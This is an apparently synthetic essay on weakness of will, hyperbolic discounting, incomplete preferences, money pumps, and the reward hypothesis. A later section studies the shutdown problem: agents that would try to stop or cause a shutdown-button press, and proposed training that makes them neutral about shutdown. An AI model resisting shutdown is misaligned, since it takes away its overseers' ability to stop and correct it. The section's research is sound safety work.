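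Martha Nussbaum concluded that if temptation depends on seeing goods as different in kind, Plato's art of measurement would change people's desires as well as inform them. Someone who came to believe in a single measure would stop being tempted. In *The Protagoras* (Nussbaum 2001), she traces Plato's radical proposals to a concern with luck, and the emigrating friend shows how that concern is connected to the single measure. If the friend matters only as a source of so many units of pleasure, an acquaintance who supplies as many units replaces her completely. The drinker is then safe from loss, but she also has no reason to grieve when her friend leaves.

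Nussbaum did not recommend this cure for akrasia because, as she argues in *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (Nussbaum and Hursthouse, 1984), belief in one measure would give love, fear and grief "an altogether different character". She warns that proposals in ethics and social choice theory that look like harmless extensions of ordinary practice could end human life "as we currently know it" if people lived by them rigorously. Most people would be worse off if a cure for akrasia also removed friendship.

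A single measure may not remove temptation, however. Alfred Mele argued in 1987 that how strongly people want something may not match how highly they value it. For example, a reward can move people more than they think it deserves because it seems close. Someone may judge that 100 dollars on Thursday is better than 50 dollars today and still be strongly drawn to the 50. Both options are money, so no difference in kind explains the pull. Nussbaum could reply that someone who wholeheartedly believed in a single measure would feel no such pull. But believing that two sums are comparable does not obviously make waiting easier.

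In 2002 the philosopher Jonathan Adler drew a contrast between beliefs and desires that supports Mele. Two incompatible beliefs weaken each other because they can't both be true, but two incompatible desires don't have to weaken each other. Someone who measures two trees and finds the distant one taller stops believing that it is shorter. Someone who decides against another glass of wine can go on wanting it as much as before. Neil Levy replied that people who reject a philosophical view may still feel drawn to it, so the contrast is not perfectly sharp, but it does hold in these two examples.

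If Mele is right, a theory that allows for Sam must also explain how Sam remains in control. Critics including Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum object that a want that moves someone regardless of what he thinks of it looks like an alien force. In that case Sam would be acting under compulsion, and Watson's question would again need an answer.

### When the better judgment is the mistake

In the cases so far, the agent judged correctly and acted wrongly. Huckleberry Finn does the opposite when he judges that he should hand over Jim but fails to do it. Alison McIntyre (1990) used his case to argue that an akratic person can be wiser than his own judgment. Nomy Arpaly (2000) went further and claimed that a better judgment has no special authority, since it is "just another belief". In her example, Emily leaves chemistry against her better judgment, but the decision fits many of her other beliefs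 and desires. Arpaly therefore calls it rational, even though Emily can't make sense of it.

Making people follow their judgment more consistently may not improve how they act, because it also makes their actions depend more on whether that judgment left anything out. If Huck had been trained always to follow his judgment, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is akratic. We know what Huck says to himself, how he feels before and afterwards, and what he does, but it isn't obvious which of these determines what he really judges. He does the right thing for the right reasons, so perhaps he judged it right. When he says that he ought to turn Jim in, he could then be using "ought" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to repeat what everyone around him thinks. But in Twain's novel Huck feels bad afterwards for having done wrong, which would be strange if he didn't accept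 the rule he broke.

In a later paper (2006), McIntyre compared two drinkers who give in. One goes out while still judging that she should stay at home. The other persuades herself at the door that going out is best after all. If akrasia is the gravest form of irrationality, the second drinker has escaped it by rationalising. McIntyre thought this absurd, and argued that giving in while remaining clear about one's reasons can be "a modest accomplishment". The first drinker still has an accurate estimate of the outcomes, which she can use when she decides again next Friday.

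Richard Holton proposed in 1999 that by "weakness of will" ordinary people mean giving up a resolution too easily, rather than acting against one's own judgment. A resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. On Monday a runner resolves to run five miles on Tuesday because she expects to feel lazy. If she does and stays in, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense, even if by then she has decided that staying in is best. Tenenbaum replies that dropping a resolution need not be irrational. He describes a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts, reconsiders when one arrives, and concludes that he should enjoy himself more. Tenenbaum adds that systematic studies of how people use the phrase do not support Holton's proposal.

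The two failures are different, whoever is right about the phrase, and psychologists can observe the one Holton describes much more easily. They can record an intention on Monday and an action on Tuesday. To observe akrasia, they would have to know what the runner judges best at the time she is sitting on the sofa.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward approaches

The psychologist George Ainslie explained many failures of resolve by the way people discount delayed rewards. In Tenenbaum's illustration, someone prefers on Tuesday to wake up sober the following Monday rather than drink on Sunday evening. As Sunday evening approaches, the appeal of drinking grows faster than that of sobriety, and his preference switches as he walks into the bar.

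A simple formula produces this pattern. If A is the size of a reward, D the delay before it arrives and k a number that measures impatience, the reward's present value is

V = A/(1 + kD)

Suppose k is 1 per day, which is extremely impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. Someone can have 50 dollars on day 10 or 100 dollars on day 13:

| When she compares them | 50 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
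| Day 0 | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

On day 0 she prefers to wait for the 100. On day 8 she is indifferent, and on day 10 she takes the 50, although she has learned nothing new about either reward.

Impatience alone would not make her change her mind. Suppose instead that she multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay. Twice the money three days later is then worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46 times as much to her as the 50, on day 0, day 10 and every day in between, so she always prefers to wait. If she multiplies by 0.7, the ratio is about 0.69, and she always prefers the 50. Economists call this pattern *exponential* discounting, and the earlier one, in which her preference changes, *hyperbolic*.

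When k is 1, the hyperbolic formula closely matches Socrates' comparison with eyesight, because it is also the rule by which objects look smaller at a distance. Suppose posts of 50 and 100 centimetres stand three paces apart in a line. As someone walks towards them and stops one pace short of the nearer post, the posts' apparent heights change in the same proportions as the values in the table.

However, the formula describes only what people choose, not what they judge to be better. When the woman takes the 50 on day 10, she may think it is better, as Socrates would expect, or she may still think the 100 is better but want the 50 more, as Mele would allow.

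### Locking the money away

Someone who foresees that her preference will reverse can try to prevent herself from acting on the new preference, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether bank customers would do something similar. With a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, they surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They asked whether each client would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven.

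About 27.5 per cent were more impatient about the near choice than about the distant one. But 19.8 per cent were more impatient about the distant choice, which hyperbolic discounting doesn't predict. Ashraf and colleagues attribute most of the second group's answers to noise, and noise may also explain some of the first group's.

The researchers offered 710 randomly selected clients a savings account from which they could withdraw nothing, except in an emergency, until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so it had no financial advantage. Even so, 202 clients (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose answers had reversed in the hyperbolic direction were about 16 percentage points more likely to do so, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. For men the difference was under 5 points and could easily have been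 due to chance.

A control group received no visit. A marketing group heard the same talk about the importance of saving and set the same kinds of goals, but couldn't open the new account. After twelve months, clients who were offered the account, including those who turned it down, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than the control group, or about four fifths of their initial savings. This estimate is imprecise, and is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The average difference from the marketing group was smaller, at 288 pesos, and not statistically significant.

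Averages in such data depend heavily on a few large savers, so the researchers also counted how many clients had saved more than before. The offer raised this share by about 10 percentage points compared with the control group and 6 compared with the marketing group, both statistically significant differences. Half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. But of the 110 accounts with a chosen date that had matured by the end of the year, all but one were left untouched by their holders.

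The clients who locked their money away evidently expected to want it too soon. They need not have expected to act against their own judgment, because a client may foresee that by December she will sincerely think a new phone is worth buying. Some may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives rather than from themselves. Still, as far as the trial could detect, many people who received encouragement and a savings goal did no better than those who received neither, while the offer of a lock made at least a modest difference.

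### From intentions to behaviour, and from numbers to meals

People who intend to do something are much more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, which accounts for 28 per cent of the differences in what people do. But a correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who already runs every week will probably intend to run next week and do it. Persuading a non-runner to form the same intention may achieve much less.

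Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the treatment moved a typical person from the middle of the control group to about its 75th percentile for intention, but only to about the 64th for behaviour.

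Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, takes this to mean that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlations had suggested. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, adds that in statistical simulations, too, changing an intention does not guarantee a change in behaviour. However, the averages combine different kinds of people, including some who intended to act and didn't, and others who acted without having intended to. Those who failed to act may have forgotten, met an obstacle or reconsidered for good reasons, so few of them may have been like Sam.

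Calorie labels come closer to what Socrates proposed, because they give people a measurement at the moment of choice. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of health research. Most of the studies took place in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. The reviewers pooled 16 randomised studies of what people selected, with 9,850 participants, and found that labels reduced the energy selected for a 600-kilocalorie meal by 11 kilocalories, or 1.8 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 kilocalories. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high.

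They found a larger reduction in what people actually ate, of 35 kilocalories or 5.9 per cent, across eight studies with 2,134 participants. They have little confidence in that figure, because most of the studies were short and took place in laboratories. Only two studies dealt with alcoholic drinks, and their results were inconclusive.

Clarke and colleagues fully included only studies they had found by August 2021. One expert who commented on the review for the Science Media Centre (2025) noted that several recent studies are missing. Newer trials could change the estimate for consumption considerably, but they would have to differ greatly from the earlier ones to turn 11 kilocalories into a large effect.

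Eleven kilocalories is very little for a single diner, but the reviewers point out that even a small reduction could matter across a whole population. The small effect doesn't prove that diners ignore their own judgment. Some never notice the label, others already had a fair idea of the figure, and many may think the meal is worth it. A label can correct a diner's estimate of the energy in a meal, but the diner still has to decide how to weigh that energy against the taste.

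### What it costs to deny that they knew

A defender of Socrates can accept all these results and still deny that anyone in the experiments had knowledge in Socrates' sense. A diner who reads "600 kcal" has not compared the later harm of the meal with the pleasure of eating it. Someone may firmly intend to exercise without clearly knowing how much it would improve her life. The bank's clients who reversed their preferences did what Socrates expected of people who judge by appearances.

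The defender can even keep the stronger claim that people never act against what they merely believe is best. Perhaps their judgment changes just long enough for them to act on it, as when Storey's cake-eater gives in. *Agency in Plato's Republic* calls this pattern diachronic akratic action. The experiments can't rule out such a change, because none of their results depends on what people judged best while they were acting. Webb and Sheeran compared behaviour with intentions, the survey in the Philippines asked about hypothetical sums, and the calorie studies recorded what people selected or ate.

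Tenenbaum takes this defence seriously, asking why a person's words should be better evidence of her judgment than her actions. But he describes a case where the defence is harder to maintain. A divorce lawyer has a famous client who has told him risqué stories about her marriage. He knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one, and immediately thinks he has done something tremendously stupid.

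If people always do what they judge best, the lawyer must have changed his judgment. He must have dropped a stable, well-founded view about his own profession for reasons he could easily recognise as bad, then taken it up again a minute later, both times without new information. Tenenbaum argues that this would be at least as irrational as acting against his judgment, and much more complicated.

The argument depends on how firmly the lawyer held his view. A momentary change of mind is harder to believe of someone who understands his reasons and has acted on them for years than of someone with a vague opinion about the right number of drinks. Tenenbaum concludes that we can more easily attribute akrasia to people who act against what they *know* to be good than to people who act against what they merely believe. This makes it harder to defend Socrates by restricting his claim to people who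 know what is good, because a change of mind is least plausible in their case.

The defender can reply that the lawyer's lapse shows he didn't really know, or that, as Aristotle might say, he wasn't using his knowledge at the party. But if one lapse disproves knowledge, knowledge prevails only by definition, as in the first of the two arguments Pasnau finds in the *Protagoras*. The lawyer then couldn't tell before the party whether he had knowledge or only a very good opinion. To make the claim that knowledge prevails informative, the defender needs some other sign of knowledge, such as being able to explain one's reasons and having stuck to them before, and the lawyer had both.

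The savers in Mindanao did not need to settle any of this. A client who expects her judgment to change in December can include that change in what she measures, and a Socratic might well call this part of the art of measurement. The account keeps her money where it is, whether in December she changes her mind or only wants the money more than she thinks she should.

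## Goods that may not fit one scale: incomplete preferences since 1962

Sam can act against his better judgment only because he has judged one option to be better. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist may think hard and still reach no overall verdict, so she has no better judgment to follow or defy. The completeness axiom excludes her case because it requires every pair of options to be ranked. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how much of utility theory still holds without that axiom. Philosophers, and later AI researchers, have argued about whether a rational agent must satisfy the axiom.

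### A pay rise that settles nothing

Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses the choice between law and the clarinet. Suppose the woman thinks neither career better than the other. The simplest explanation is that they are equally good, and the *small-improvement argument* tests it by adding 1,000 dollars a year to the lawyer's salary:

- Neither career is better than the other.
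- Law with the pay rise is better than law without it.
- Law with the pay rise is still not better than the clarinet.
- If the two careers had been equally good, anything better than law would also have been better than the clarinet.
- So they were not equally good.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) illustrates the difference with smaller goods. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if it gains a dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls her attitude to the egg and the album a *preferential gap*, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

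A gap in someone's preferences need not make their choices irrational. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) suggests that the argument may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the person's ranking is complete. If the woman were indifferent between the clarinet and each version of law, she would violate transitivity by preferring the better-paid version to the other, but her preferences are consistent if she has gaps instead.

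### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

One explanation is that the careers are *incomparable*, meaning that no overall comparison between them holds. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, rejects this with her chaining argument. Here, the argument starts with a dismal clarinet career of one badly paid wedding a year, which is plainly worse than law and therefore comparable with it. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, eventually turns this career into the one the woman is considering. Chang thinks that so small a difference can't make comparable things incomparable, so the clarinet career she is considering must also be comparable with law.

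Chang adds a fourth relation, *parity*, to what she calls the trichotomy of better, worse and equally good, which most philosophers had assumed covers all comparable things. Two careers are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Such careers are typically good in different ways but similar in overall value.

Arguments that rely on a chain of small steps are suspect, however. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "heap" is. On his view, it is indeterminate which career is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The careers are therefore neither incomparable nor on a par.

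Broome's argument uses a *collapsing principle*. Roughly, if it is false that the clarinet is better than law, but not false that law is better than the clarinet, then law is better. As the lawyer's salary rises from nothing to a fortune, the clarinet is better at the bottom and law is better at the top. Broome assumes, for contradiction, that for some salaries in between it is plainly false that either is better. That range is unlikely to end at an exact dollar, so near its upper end it should be unclear whether law is better but still false that the clarinet is. The collapsing principle then implies that law is better, which contradicts its being unclear. Broome concludes that it is vague which career is better throughout the middle range.

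Gustafsson (2013) offers a counterexample to the collapsing principle but agrees that vagueness can defeat the small-improvement argument. If it is indeterminate whether the better-paid law career is better than the clarinet career, we are not entitled to the argument's premise that it isn't.

Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word "bald", but that the woman would still wonder which career to take after deciding how to use "better". This is a strong reply to the view that the vagueness is only verbal, but it is weaker against the view that the woman's own standards for a good career are imprecise.

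The dispute affects what a single score for each career could mean. If Broome is right, the scores can represent one acceptable way of making "better" precise. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, any two scores misrepresent the relation between them.

### Utility without completeness

To score the drinker's evening with a film at 0.7, the interviewer had to find the exact odds at which the drinker was indifferent between the film and a gamble. Aumann doubted that such odds always exist. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) reports his example of someone comparing a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is likely and the lottery if coffee is unlikely. At a range of odds in between, she may neither have a preference nor be indifferent.

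Aumann proved that if the remaining axioms hold in a suitable form, some utility function still gives a higher average to whichever of two gambles the person prefers. But a higher average for one gamble doesn't show that she prefers it.

Later theorists, including Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004, recovered the other direction by using a set of utility functions. One option is better than another only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose the woman scores her careers for income and fulfilment. One function, u₁, gives income a weight of 0.6 and fulfilment 0.4, and the other, u₂, reverses these weights:

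| Option | Income | Fulfilment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law with the pay rise | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Clarinet | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Both functions rank law with the pay rise above law without it. But u₁ ranks both versions of law above the clarinet and u₂ ranks both below it, so her preferences don't rank either version against the clarinet. If the rise were large enough to take the income score above 10.5, u₂ would also rank law above the clarinet, and she would prefer law.

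If she replaced the two functions with their average, law would score 6, law with the pay rise 6.5 and the clarinet 6. The average correctly ranks law with the pay rise above ordinary law, but it also ranks it above the clarinet, which she does not. Treating small differences in score as undecided wouldn't fix this, because law with the pay rise leads both alternatives by 0.5. Any margin wide enough to leave its comparison with the clarinet undecided would do the same to its comparison with ordinary law.

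The same method gives Aumann's range of odds. Let coffee score 0 and tea 1 on both functions, while cocoa scores 0.4 on one and 0.7 on the other. If p is the probability of coffee, the lottery between coffee and tea scores 1 − p on both functions. It scores higher than cocoa on both when p is below 0.3 and lower on both when p is above 0.6. When p is between 0.3 and 0.6, the lottery scores higher than cocoa on one function and lower on the other.

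The woman may have finished deliberating and still have both functions. She need not be uncertain about the weights, which would mean suspecting that one function is correct and the other mistaken. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review several other techniques of this kind, but note that work on the preferences of people and artificial agents often assumes a complete ranking.

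### The money pump

The main argument that gaps are irrational is that an exploiter could use them to take a person's money. Suppose a recruiter has promised the woman a place in a law firm, and she knows in advance every exchange he will offer:

1. He offers to exchange the law place for a clarinet post. She doesn't prefer law to the clarinet, so nothing in her preferences forbids the exchange.
2. He then offers to exchange the clarinet post for the law place, less a fee of 100 dollars. She doesn't prefer the clarinet to law at that price, so nothing forbids this exchange either.

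If she accepts both offers, she has paid 100 dollars for a place she could have kept for free. But her preferences never require her to accept. She might keep the clarinet post, in which case the recruiter would gain nothing.

Thornley argues that she can always avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the free law place, she refuses to buy it back and stays with the clarinet. He also argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if they are transitive and she foresees her own choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires her to take Z, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both Y and Z were worse, and kept X.

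Gustafsson had considered and rejected a similar way out in *Money-Pump Arguments*. When the recruiter makes his second offer, the free law place is gone, so only the options still open should guide her, and she has no preference between them. If she pays the 100 dollars and regrets it, she should regret giving up the free place, since that was when she turned down something better. Gustafsson concludes that the first exchange was irrational whatever she does next, because it could lead to something worse than the free law place but not to anything she prefers to it.

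This rule of precaution protects her from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build another in which she *must* lose money. She again starts with the free law place:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, less $100 | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | Law, less $200 | Offer 3 follows |
| 3 | Clarinet | Offer 4 follows |
| 4 | Clarinet, less $100 | She keeps law for free |

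She reasons backwards from the last offer:

- **Offer 4:** She has no preference between law and the clarinet less 100 dollars, so she might take either.
- **Offer 3:** Declining might leave her with the clarinet less 100 dollars, which is worse than the free clarinet, and could bring nothing she prefers to it. Precaution requires her to accept.
- **Offer 2:** She is in effect choosing between law less 200 dollars and the clarinet. She might take either.
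- **Offer 1:** Declining might therefore cost her 200 dollars and could bring nothing she prefers to law less 100. Precaution requires her to accept.

So she pays 100 dollars at once, although she could have declined everything and kept her place for free. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to meet such a recruiter, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

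Thornley's policy would protect her here too. Once she has declined law less 100 dollars, she will refuse law less 200, and once she has declined the free clarinet, she will refuse the clarinet less 100. She can therefore decline the first offer and end up with law or the clarinet without paying for either. Gustafsson still objects that the policy relies on options she can no longer have.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly argues that, with a set of rankings, a sequence of exchanges could be irrational although each exchange is acceptable. In the two-step pump, u₂ supports giving up law for the clarinet and u₁ supports buying law back, but neither ranking supports doing both. Gustafsson answers that if no single choice is irrational, nothing ever directs the woman away from completing the sequence.

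A policy can still guide her choice, and the objection that she is honouring sunk costs is weaker here than usual. People who sit through a terrible film because they paid for the ticket give up a better evening, but the woman gives up nothing she prefers by staying with the clarinet. The policy makes her choice depend on her history, so someone with the same preferences and the same two options but a different history might choose differently. Gustafsson regards this as irrational, but it doesn't leave her worse off by her own standards. His argument for transitivity also assumes completeness, so anyone who accepts Thornley's reply needs another reason to accept that axiom.

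### When one good always comes first

Strict priority also defeats a single scale, though it need not leave any options unranked. Suppose the drinker gives her emigrating friend's life strict priority over money, so that money matters only between options that are equally safe for him. Consider three outcomes:

- He lives and she gains 10 dollars.
- He lives and she gains nothing.
- He dies.

The continuity axiom requires some gamble between the best and the worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. For her, no gamble is. She thinks any gamble with a chance of his death, however small, is worse than the middle outcome, and if the chance is zero, she gets the best outcome, which is better.

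The loss of his life would have to be worth more than 10 million dollars to outweigh her 10-dollar gain at a risk of one in a million, and more than 10 billion dollars at a risk of one in a billion. No finite figure is large enough for every risk. Mathematicians call values like these *non-Archimedean*.

The drawback of strict priority is that any difference in risk to the prior good, however tiny, decides the choice. If a taxi to the airport is safer than her own car by one chance in a billion, she must pay the fare, even if it takes all her savings. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so money would almost never affect her decisions.

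She could ignore differences in risk below, for example, one in 5,000. But then she would ignore each of a thousand drives that add a one in 10,000 risk, though together they give him about a 9.5 per cent chance of dying. Or she could give his life a very large finite value, which restores continuity but means that enough money could outweigh his life. If she keeps strict priority, it isn't clear that she can be exploited. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

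### Uncertain objectives and hard choices

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions in the strict mathematical sense. His examples include medical decision support, autonomous weapons and rigidly rule-based bureaucracies. He relies on proofs that no formal definition of what is good for a population can be consistent with all of people's strongest moral intuitions.

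One well-known conflict involves three populations. A contains many people with excellent lives. A+ adds a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Z contains the same people as A+, all with lives that are barely worth living but slightly better than the worst lives in A+, and its total well-being is higher. Many people think A is better than Z, Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, which is a cycle that no utility function can represent.

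Eckersley turns such impossibility results into "uncertainty theorems", which set lower bounds on how uncertain a system should be. The cycle gives a simple bound. If the three judgments can't all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1, so nobody can reasonably be more than two-thirds confident in every one of them.

This is a good reason for a machine not to treat one theory of population ethics as certain. It doesn't show that the machine's preferences should be incomplete, because it could assign probabilities to several theories and maximise an average across them. Someone who wants the machine to leave some options unranked must also explain why that average would be wrong.

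Chang gives such a reason. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she observes that engineers handle trade-offs in two ways. To find the best person to hire, they may use a proxy, such as similarity to successful employees' CVs, or weight several criteria and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Both methods assume that the candidates have a correct ranking, which no adjustment will find if two candidates are on a par.

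In a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, Ruth Chang argues that engineers should teach models to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who would then commit to one of the options. She expects this to be expensive but calls it necessary for alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

Her proposal requires a system to tell a hard choice from a choice it knows too little about. Engineers could use the small-improvement argument as a partial test, by making one candidate slightly better and seeing whether the people they consult now agree on that candidate. But people may also stay undecided because they lack information, and more research would help with that but not with parity. If engineers can't separate the two cases, the system will either ask people about almost everything or settle some hard choices by itself.

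### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley has a different reason for wanting AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. He wants people to always be able to stop these systems, so that they remain correctable. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he asks how to create agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

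He has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and the slightest improvement to either one ends that indifference, just as the eleventh dollar did with the two pots.

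Designers could instead give obedience strict priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models each of a robot's acts as a pair, one entry for whether it shuts down and one for what else it does. A robot that always ranked obedience first would never trade it for success at its task. But it might neglect the task to cut its chance of missing a command from one in a billion to one in two billion.

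Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring some runs to others of the same length. A longer run could then become much more rewarding without giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown. To train this, he lowers the agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The researchers score an agent's neutrality between lengths as

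neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. They also score its usefulness, by dividing the coins it collects by the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both.

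Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. Both count as perfectly useful because each collects every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he would be richer if he didn't pay his taxes, whether or not he is jailed, and ignores that not paying could send him to jail. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

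Other critics doubt that the gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. Their model treats the agent as a group of subagents that can make contracts. Suppose the agent expects two choices, one that would raise u₁ by 5 and lower u₂ by 1, and another that would do the reverse. Neither choice is better on both functions, but accepting both raises each function by 4. As an agent makes more of these bargains, it behaves more as if it had a single function. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen disputes the claim that gaps force agents into plans that are worse by their own standards, and offers theorems to the contrary.

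*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that choosing at random between two options isn't the kind of gap that matters, which is an unwillingness to give up either option to get the other. It adds that a one-dimensional reward presumably can't train that unwillingness. The grid agents did choose at random. An agent that still does so when the long game offers 100 coins isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense, because a large improvement hasn't made it prefer the long game. But this doesn't show whether it would also refuse to trade one game length for the other.

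Thorstad also doubts that the problem calls for a remedy that sacrifices so much. When he tells his dog to drop something, the dog obeys, though it would have preferred to eat the thing if he had said nothing. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running in general but to stop when someone asks. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. His alternative would preserve the 100 coins, but it requires a system that cares enough about what people want, or about the disaster they are warning it of. Thornley's neutral agent would have no reason to resist being stopped even if it cared only about coins.

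## A single number as a machine's goal: the reward hypothesis and its critics

Thornley and his colleagues used *reinforcement learning* to train their grid agents to collect coins. An engineer chooses how to score each thing a system does with a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The engineer therefore has to put everything that matters on one scale, as Bentham tried to do for legislators. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a reward can capture any goal. Other researchers have since worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

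### States, actions and rewards

A robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its *state* is the information about its situation that it can use to decide what to do, such as where it is and what it is carrying. In each state it takes an *action*, such as turning left or putting a parcel down. It then receives a reward and enters a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that specifies, for every state, either an action or a probability for each available action.

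If r₀ is the robot's first reward, r₁ its second and so on, its *return* is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and determines the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps later counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. This is exponential discounting, so the robot's preferences won't reverse as a reward gets nearer.

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. At first the robot acts more or less at random, and the algorithm gradually makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. The engineer needs to score deliveries but doesn't need to know the best route. A robot that has found the best policy and follows it has no weakness of will. If it still does the wrong thing, either the reward is wrong or the robot's state leaves out relevant information.

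### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the stronger claim that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagined a system that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. They concluded that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence in a rich enough environment.

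Someone could accept this and still reject Sutton's original hypothesis, because a system might become extremely capable by trying to collect pebbles even if no reward expresses what its designers wanted it to do.

### When preferences fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions under which a reward can represent someone's preferences. They start with preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the utility it adds:

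reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from an arbitrary starting value, so the hypothesis seems to follow. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, so a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Engineers normally use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the most recent state and action.

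Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to get a Markov reward. Suppose someone prefers one history to another by a certain amount, and the same extra step is added at the start of both. The preference may shrink by a factor γ that depends on the extra step, but it must not reverse. Given their way of comparing policies over time, they prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

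Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, an agent passes through two states and must choose each of two actions in exactly one of them. Imagine a robot that paints the front door of a house and then the back door, with red and blue paint, and must use each colour once. Its state tells it only which door it is at. The engineer has four numbers to choose, one for each colour at each door:

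- Acceptable: (front red + back blue) and (front blue + back red)
- Unacceptable: (front red + back red) and (front blue + back blue)

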